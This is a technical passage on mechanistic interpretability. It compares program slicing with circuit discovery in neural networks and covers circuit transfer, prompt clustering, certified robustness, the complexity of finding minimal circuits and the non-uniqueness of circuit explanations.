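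The gain on echo is harder to interpret. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons shift the repeat circuit's activations towards those of another operation the model can perform, and they take the result as a sign of some modularity. A union of the circuits for reverse and for swapping the first and last symbols did less well, reaching 33% on a third operation but falling from 94% to 60% on swapping. Evidently, the behavior of two separate circuits is not enough to predict what their union will do.

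### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues instead combined prompts from unrelated tasks before the search, to see whether they could tell from the resulting circuit that the prompts were mixed. The tasks were addition, the Mary and John task, sequence completion (continuing a repeated sequence) and entity binding (the task about objects in boxes).

These are the results for addition and entity binding on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits made of the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score:

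| Discovery set | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as both of them. Rai and colleagues saw similar results on GPT-2 small, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with two other ways of scoring edges. High faithfulness across a discovery set is therefore not evidence that the network handles all the prompts the same way.

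Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. So the mixed circuit is mostly a selection of edges from the other two rather than a new mechanism that serves both tasks. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges must have been unnecessary, at least when the mixed circuit's other edges are present.

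### Variants of the same task

To test whether prompts within a single task can differ in the way that addition and entity binding do, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Each variant changed the complexity (three people instead of two), the grammar (passive instead of active), or the subject matter (single letters instead of names). They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from each related variant.

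A circuit from variant i transfers to variant j if it does about as well there as j's own circuit. The shortfall is

faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

and Rai and colleagues counted a failure only when this was larger than they would expect from chance variation between test prompts. Over the three models, they compared 136 pairs:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
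|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Either circuit could replace the other in fewer than a third of the pairs. This total mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. The clearest pattern in entity binding depends on the object's position in the list. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of the edges that appeared in either, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%.

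Comparing circuits to program slices makes one-way transfer less surprising. Mastroeni and Zanardini prove that a slice for one set of inputs also works for any subset of it. The reverse need not hold. Similarly, in Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs with no transfer as their strongest evidence that a network can use different mechanisms for the same task. These pairs are good evidence that each circuit lacks something the other variant needs, but weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms. In the seven-line program, the slices for n = 1 and n = 2 also fail on each other's input, although both come from one short procedure in which different lines matter for different inputs. Work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which Rai and colleagues cite, gives some independent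 support for multiple mechanisms in entity binding. It found three interacting mechanisms where earlier researchers had described a single circuit.

The transfer test can also miss differences in mechanism. Rai and colleagues cite evidence from Nikankin and colleagues that language models add numbers using a collection of separate heuristics, yet none of the addition pairs failed in both directions. If the prompts in every variant trigger mostly the same heuristics, each circuit will contain most of them and transfer well. The test detects different mechanisms only when they happen to correspond to the variants that researchers chose.

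### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues therefore propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits, using the network's own behaviour instead of the task's name. Their method works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, record which edges make up 99% of the total score. This gives a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per edge.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
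4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to put prompts with similar numbers in the same group.
5. Run an ordinary discovery method on each group.

This method separated different tasks perfectly. For example, on GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of Mary and John prompts and sequence completion prompts into seven groups, four with only Mary and John prompts and three with only sequence completion prompts. Circuits from the sequence completion groups were highly faithful on that task but scored near zero on almost all the Mary and John prompts. When Rai and colleagues divided the prompts at random, the circuits worked on both tasks, because each random group contained both kinds of prompt.

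The results were more mixed within a single task. For all seven pairs of variants with no transfer, the method put the two variants in different groups, and 87% to 100% of the prompts were in a group where their own variant dominated. But only four of the seven pairs gave circuits that clearly specialised in one variant, compared with two when the prompts were divided at random. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants in these tests, because it made too many groups when it set the number itself. They present the groups as hypotheses to test, not as established mechanisms.

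Even if prompts were grouped perfectly, a separate circuit for each group could omit whatever the network uses to choose between procedures. In the seven-line program, the separate slices for n = 1 and n = 2 both omit line 4, which determines which slice applies. Researchers also have no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group, or to describe in words what the prompts in a group have in common. Without such a description, the groups don't provide the condition that a conditioned slice would need.

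### When different circuits do the same thing

A network may process different prompts in the same way even when the circuits found for them differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a June 2026 paper by Bayat Makou and colleagues, tests this by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words are. In the task, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and has to continue with D.

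One study used five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurred in the models' training text, and added a control set of tokens drawn in proportion to their frequency. Running ACDC three times on each model for each of these five conditions gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models have special machinery for rare words. The other tests pointed the other way:

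- Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands.
- A core of edges common to most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
- Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands showed that the network could use them interchangeably.
- Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits, which worked equally well.

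Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. They think networks contain many edges that can substitute for one another, and that small differences between prompts affect which ones ACDC keeps. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The tests used for word frequency also detected this difference, which makes the word-frequency result much stronger. They could still have missed an accuracy advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage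 points, or specialisation among the features inside a component.

The two studies are consistent, because changing word frequency alters a copying task only superficially, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first could well require different processing. Edge overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer, and running each circuit on the other's prompts is much more informative. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way, and still 45% for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

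### Could a circuit be independent of its inputs?

The static slice of GPT-2 small for a 14-token prompt is correct for every prompt of that length, but it keeps 92% of the nodes. Outside special cases such as Tracr's compiled networks, a small circuit can cover only a limited set of inputs, although that set can still be infinite.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad and colleagues certify circuits for such sets. Besides varying the replacement values, they vary the image that the circuit itself receives. They start from a few chosen images and consider every image z within a small distance of one of them. A circuit is input-robust if, for every such z,

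|circuit's output on z − network's output on z| ≤ δ

with fixed replacement values, here zero, and a tolerance δ. The verifier again works on two joined copies of the network, but this time both receive the same image. They compared circuits from a search that certifies each removal in this way with circuits from a search that tests only sampled images:

| Images | Robust: sampled | Robust: certified | Parts kept: sampled | Parts kept: certified | Time: sampled | Time: certified |
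|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most of the circuits found using sampled images can exceed the tolerance on an image very similar to one where they stayed within it. This is a serious weakness, because such images are the easiest new inputs for a circuit. Circuits without this weakness were only 2% to 26% larger, but finding them took thousands of times as long.

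The certified sets contain infinitely many images, but they are tiny compared with all the images a classifier might receive. If each pixel of an MNIST image could vary by 1% of its range, the set around a handwritten 7 would include slightly lighter and darker versions of it. It would not include the same 7 moved one pixel to the left, because that turns some pixels at the edges of the strokes from black to white. A different person's 7 would differ even more. Certifying a circuit for "images of a 7" would require a formal definition of those images, which nobody has.

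Changing a prompt means replacing whole tokens, so text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly darker pixel. But because tokens are discrete, a narrow template allows only finitely many prompts, and researchers could test all of them. For example, there are 500,500 prompts of the form "10 + 50 =" that use whole numbers from 0 upwards and have a sum below 1,000. A circuit that stayed within a fixed tolerance on every one would be the nearest thing to a conditioned slice for addition, although the guarantee would not cover "What is ten plus fifty?"

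## Smallest slices, smallest circuits and whether there is only one

People read slices and circuits to understand a larger program or network, so smaller ones are usually better. No algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. Finding the smallest circuit in a network is possible in principle, but it can take impractically long, and several circuits may be equally small.

### Why no slicer always finds the smallest slice

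Weiser proved this in 1984 with a program like the following:

```
1  read x
2  if x > 0:
       (any code that doesn't involve x)
3      x = 1
   else:
4      x = 2
5  write x
```

Suppose the criterion is `x` at line 5. If the code in the middle eventually halts, the slice must include line 3, because the original writes 1 for every positive input. If that code runs forever, the original never reaches line 5 on positive inputs. A slice only has to match the original on inputs for which the original halts, so the smallest slice omits line 3. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore determine whether any piece of code halts, which no algorithm can do.

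Endless loops aren't the only difficulty. This program always halts:

```
1  read n
2  x = 0
3  if n is even, greater than 2 and not the sum of two primes:
4      x = 1
5  write x
```

The smallest slice for `x` omits lines 3 and 4 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, meaning that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A slicer would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether to keep those lines.

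Practical slicers avoid such questions by looking only at which variables each statement reads and changes. Even then, Weiser's algorithm can keep too much, as a simplified version of one of his examples shows:

```
1  a = 7
2  while passes remain:
3      if c is even:
4          b = a;  x = 1
       else:
5          c = b;  y = 2
6  write x + y
```

The value from line 1 can reach `c` through `b`, and `c` determines which branch runs, so the algorithm keeps line 1. But the value can reach `c` only after both branches have run. By then `x` is 1 and `y` is 2, and further passes can't change either. Weiser reports that the algorithm misses the smallest slice of this restricted kind only in unusual cases like this one.

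Dynamic slicing has a similar problem. Laurence, Danicic and Hierons (2017), in *On the computational complexity of dynamic slicing problems for program schemas*, studied slicing that uses a program's structure and the path of one run, but not what its functions compute. With only this information, a slicer can quickly check whether a given reduced program is a dynamic slice in Korel and Laski's sense. But deciding whether any slice is smaller than the whole program is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

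### Why a network is different

Weiser's proof doesn't apply to a trained network, because the network has a fixed number of parts and a pass through it always finishes. A researcher could find the smallest circuit for a set of prompts by testing every possible circuit on every prompt. But a graph with 32,000 edges, like the one for GPT-2 small, has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

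Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether there are shortcuts. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treated each neuron as a part, and replaced removed neurons' outputs with zero. These are four of the problems they analysed:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
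| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| Find a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every circuit giving the network's output | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit of any size that gives the network's output on one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time |

In the first problem, checking a proposed circuit is easy because one run is enough, but finding one is hard. In the second, even the check is hard because it has to cover every input. Researchers can therefore translate the first problem into a standard type of logic puzzle, for which programmers have spent decades improving solvers, but there is probably no efficient translation of this kind for the second.

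Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Approximating it is also hard, since Adolfi and colleagues show that, under the usual assumptions about complexity, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons.

These are worst-case results, so they show that some networks are hard to search, not that trained language models are. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against this. In the experiments they cite, existing methods returned circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary, which doesn't rule out a better method.

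### Four kinds of minimal circuit

"Minimal" can mean several things short of "smallest". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* separates four meanings using a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂.
- v₆ outputs x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0.

The network combines all six outputs by exclusive-or (⊕), which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the result is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if, when the parts outside it output 0, it still gives x₂ for all four possible inputs.

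A faithful circuit is:

- quasi-minimal if removing at least one of its parts, alone, makes it unfaithful;
- locally minimal if removing any one of its parts makes it unfaithful;
- subset-minimal if removing any part or group of parts makes it unfaithful;
- cardinally minimal, or smallest, if no faithful circuit has fewer parts.

| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
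|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₆ | Yes | No | No | No |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| v₂, v₄ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| v₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first circuit, v₁ is essential but v₆ contributes nothing. In the second, removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is right. The third circuit gives x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and needs both parts, although v₁ would do the job alone. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is locally minimal too, since removing any one of the five changes the output.)

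### Where a search by deletion stops

ORBS stops after a full pass that deletes nothing. At that point, deleting any single remaining line would either prevent the program from building or change the chosen values. This is local minimality, if a faithful program is one that builds and gives the right values. ORBS tries deleting neighbouring lines together only when deleting fewer prevents the program from building, so it could get stuck on this program, where `a` and `b` are inputs:

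```
1  y = b
2  y = y ⊕ a
3  y = y ⊕ a
4  write y
```

Lines 2 and 3 cancel each other out. If ORBS deleted only one of them, the program would still build but would give the wrong value whenever `a` is 1, so ORBS would put the line back each time.

A search that removes one part at a time also does badly on the six-part network. It can remove only v₆, because removing any other part changes the output. It returns five parts when one would be enough, and repeating the pass doesn't help.

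The weaker kinds of minimality take fewer tests. For a quasi-minimal circuit, a researcher can list the parts and use binary search to find a number k such that removing the first k parts leaves the circuit faithful but removing one more doesn't. The search starts by removing the first half of the list, then removes more parts if the rest is still faithful and restores some if it isn't, halving the uncertain range each time. With 32,000 edges this takes 15 tests, but the circuit could still contain nearly the whole network. Testing every edge once takes 32,000 tests. Repeating these passes until no edge can be removed guarantees local minimality, but could take about 512 million tests.

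ACDC tests each edge at most once, so even local minimality isn't guaranteed. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why its circuits often contain parts that could be removed. They leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit, even for one input and with no limit on the circuit's size.

### When adding a part breaks a circuit

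A search by deletion gets stuck when removing one part breaks the circuit but removing more would repair it. This can't happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, a single pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit D. Choose a part that is in C but not in D. When the search tested this part, the current circuit still contained all of C, so the circuit without the part contained all of D. By monotonicity, that circuit was faithful, so the search would have removed the part, which contradicts the part being in C.

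Slices don't have this property in general. De Lucia and colleagues give this example:

```
1  x = 2
2  x = x + 1
3  y = x
4  x = 2
5  x = x + 1
6  y = x
```

The final value of `y` is 3. Lines 1, 2 and 6 alone also give 3, so they form a slice for that value. Adding line 5 changes the result to 4, because `x` is now increased twice without line 4 to reset it.

Ordinary faithfulness isn't monotonic either. On the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit that contains it was off by 0.46. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the smaller circuit would pass.

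Hadad and colleagues also construct a network with three neurons. For inputs x between 0 and 1, the first two neurons each output max(0, x) and the third outputs x. The network computes the first minus the second plus the third, so its output is always x. When neurons outside the circuit are set to zero, the third neuron alone is faithful, but adding the first gives 2x.

Their certified test, which requires a circuit to stay within a tolerance for whole ranges of inputs and replacement values, is monotonic under two conditions:

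1. The range that supplies the replacement values includes every input on which the circuit has to work.
2. Any values that separate parts take on different inputs in that range also occur together on some single input in it.

If both conditions hold, putting a part back gives a larger circuit whose possible outputs are a subset of the smaller one's. The restored part carries its value for the current input. The first condition means that this value was already among the replacement values, and the second means that it was already tested in combination with the others.

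The second condition is hard to meet, and the network with three neurons doesn't meet it. Its first two neurons always output the same value, so one never outputs 0.2 while the other outputs 0.7. The third neuron alone passes the certified test because the other two cancel out, whatever value they take. But if we put the first neuron back, x is 0.2, and the second neuron's replacement value comes from an input of 0.7, the output is 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.3 when it should be 0.2. Parts of a trained network often respond to the same things, so many combinations of their values may never occur.

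### Finding the smallest circuit through blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest using blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful. If the test is monotonic, a blocking set is any set whose removal makes the full network unfaithful.

Suppose a network needs part A and at least one of parts B and C. The blocking sets are {A}, {B, C} and any larger set containing one of these. The smallest faithful circuits are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are also the smallest sets that overlap every blocking set.

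This holds for every monotonic test. A faithful circuit must overlap every blocking set, because otherwise it would remain intact when that set was removed. Conversely, a set that overlaps every blocking set must be faithful. If it weren't, all the parts outside it would form a blocking set that it doesn't overlap. Similarly, a smallest set that overlaps every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. Finding such a set is the third problem in the table from Adolfi and colleagues, and it is the problem to solve when the aim is to disable a behaviour completely.

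To find the smallest circuit, the algorithm removes parts from the full network one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and records each removal that breaks the network as a blocking set. After each stage, it computes the smallest set that contains at least one part from every blocking set found so far. In the example, the first stage finds the blocking set {A}, so the computed set is also {A}. {A} isn't faithful as a circuit, but it shows that the smallest circuit has at least one part. The second stage finds {B, C} and gives either {A, B} or {A, C}. Both are faithful, so the search can stop there, because no smaller circuit can exist.

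Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images with their 31-neuron digit classifier, removing up to three neurons at once. In some runs, the ordinary one-pass search had already found a circuit as small as this lower bound allows, so assuming monotonicity, no smaller circuit exists. There are 4,991 ways to remove one, two or three neurons out of 31. With 32,000 edges, there are more than five trillion ways to remove up to three, and the verifier has to check each one.

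### Several minimal slices of one program

De Lucia's six-line program shows that there can be more than one smallest slice. No two-line slice gives 3 as the final value of `y`, but four three-line slices do: lines 1, 2 and 3; lines 1, 2 and 6; lines 1, 5 and 6; and lines 4, 5 and 6.

Here the duplicates are easy to see, because the program does the same thing twice. Laurence and colleagues found a less obvious case for dynamic slices, in which the slicer doesn't know what any function computes. In a loop, the program gives `x` a starting value, may overwrite it with a value P, may then overwrite it with a value Q, and finally tests `x`. The run to be preserved includes these passes:

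1. The usual starting value passes the test.
2. P overwrites it and passes.
3. Q overwrites it and passes.
4. The loop uses a different starting value, then overwrites it with P and then with Q, which passes.

A slicer can delete the code for Q, because `x` is then P on the fourth pass, and P has already passed the test. It can instead delete the code for P and leave Q. If it deletes both, the fourth pass tests the starting value of `x`, which the original run never tested and which might fail. So there are two minimal slices. Laurence and colleagues warn that a slicer that deletes one statement at a time can miss the best slice.

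This choice doesn't arise for slicers that follow a dependence graph, because the same graph and criterion always give the same slice. For De Lucia's program, they return lines 4, 5 and 6. In general, the slice they return isn't guaranteed to be minimal.

### Counting circuits and their readings

In circuit discovery, the question of which parts of the network carry out a behaviour may have more than one answer, and so may the separate question of what those parts compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the answers to both questions in networks small enough to check every circuit.

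Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with the rest of the original network removed. Of these circuits, 85 got every answer right.

Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to read each of the 85 circuits as a diagram of logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any output above 0.5 counts as "true", but AND if only outputs above 1.5 do. They accepted a reading if every neuron in the circuit could be assigned a gate that fitted its actual outputs. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. This count treats readings that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as the same, and leaves out readings in which several neurons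 together represent one gate.

The figure of 85 probably overstates how ambiguous the choice of parts is, because it includes circuits that contain other working circuits. A program likewise has many slices if unnecessary statements are allowed. In the Boolean network with six parts, 16 of the 64 possible circuits are faithful, but only five are subset-minimal and only one is the smallest. The test also checks only whether the answers are right, so a circuit can pass even if its output values differ from the network's.

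Choosing the smallest circuit would reduce the number of possible explanations, but Méloux and colleagues report that more than one remained in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. Size also doesn't help in choosing whether to interpret the same neuron as an OR or an AND.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, even though the larger counts exclude the less sparse circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline wasn't statistically significant beyond four gates.

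Méloux and colleagues also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. For each proposed match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that both gave the same result. They tested two algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates and found 159 matches that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm. Intervening inside the network therefore didn't single out one algorithm either.

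It's less clear how far this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, so the problem isn't confined to logic gates. But those layers had only three neurons each, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can arrive at different circuit descriptions of the same language model behaviour depending on how they analyse it, and describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

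### Reading a slice and reading a circuit

Having several minimal slices is usually a smaller problem than having several circuits, because a slice consists of statements whose meaning the programming language defines. In the word counter, `words = words + 1` adds one to a variable in every slice that contains it, so a programmer can tell what the line does even without knowing why it was written. Someone comparing two slices of De Lucia's program can see that they do the same thing with different copies of the same lines.

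A circuit's parts have no such definitions. After finding the right neurons, a researcher still has to work out what each one computes, and the exclusive-or experiment shows that hundreds of explanations can fit their outputs. A researcher can also make mistakes in finding a part and assigning its function at the same time. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, circuit discovery usually assumes that each basic part performs exactly one operation. If a head does two jobs, a circuit can correctly include the head while its description misses one of them.

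The choice between slices can matter because a minimal slice can misrepresent how the original program works. In the six-line program, the final value of `y` comes from line 4. The slice with lines 1, 5 and 6 gives the right value, but it links line 5 to line 1, a dependence that the original program doesn't have. If line 4 should have been `x = 7`, someone reading this slice to find the bug wouldn't see the faulty line. A programmer can return to the source code and trace the value by hand, but in a network, tracing a value back leads to nearly every earlier component.

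### What any working circuit can be used for

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets someone predict or control the system. They mention a dispute over a method for locating variables inside a network. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method can activate normally dormant pathways and so misdescribe the mechanism. The method's developers replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control.

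For some purposes, any working circuit is enough. A developer who needs a small network that computes exclusive-or, for example, can use any of the 85 circuits. Adolfi and colleagues say that a minimal circuit, which stops working if any neuron is removed, is useful to someone who wants to study it in isolation. But one circuit chosen at random isn't enough for someone who wants to stop the full network, because the network may have backups.

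Reproducing the network's output is also not enough to explain how the network computes it. In the six-part Boolean network, v₁ alone gives x₂, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. Either circuit could replace the network, but neither describes what the network does, because the network always combines the outputs of all six parts.
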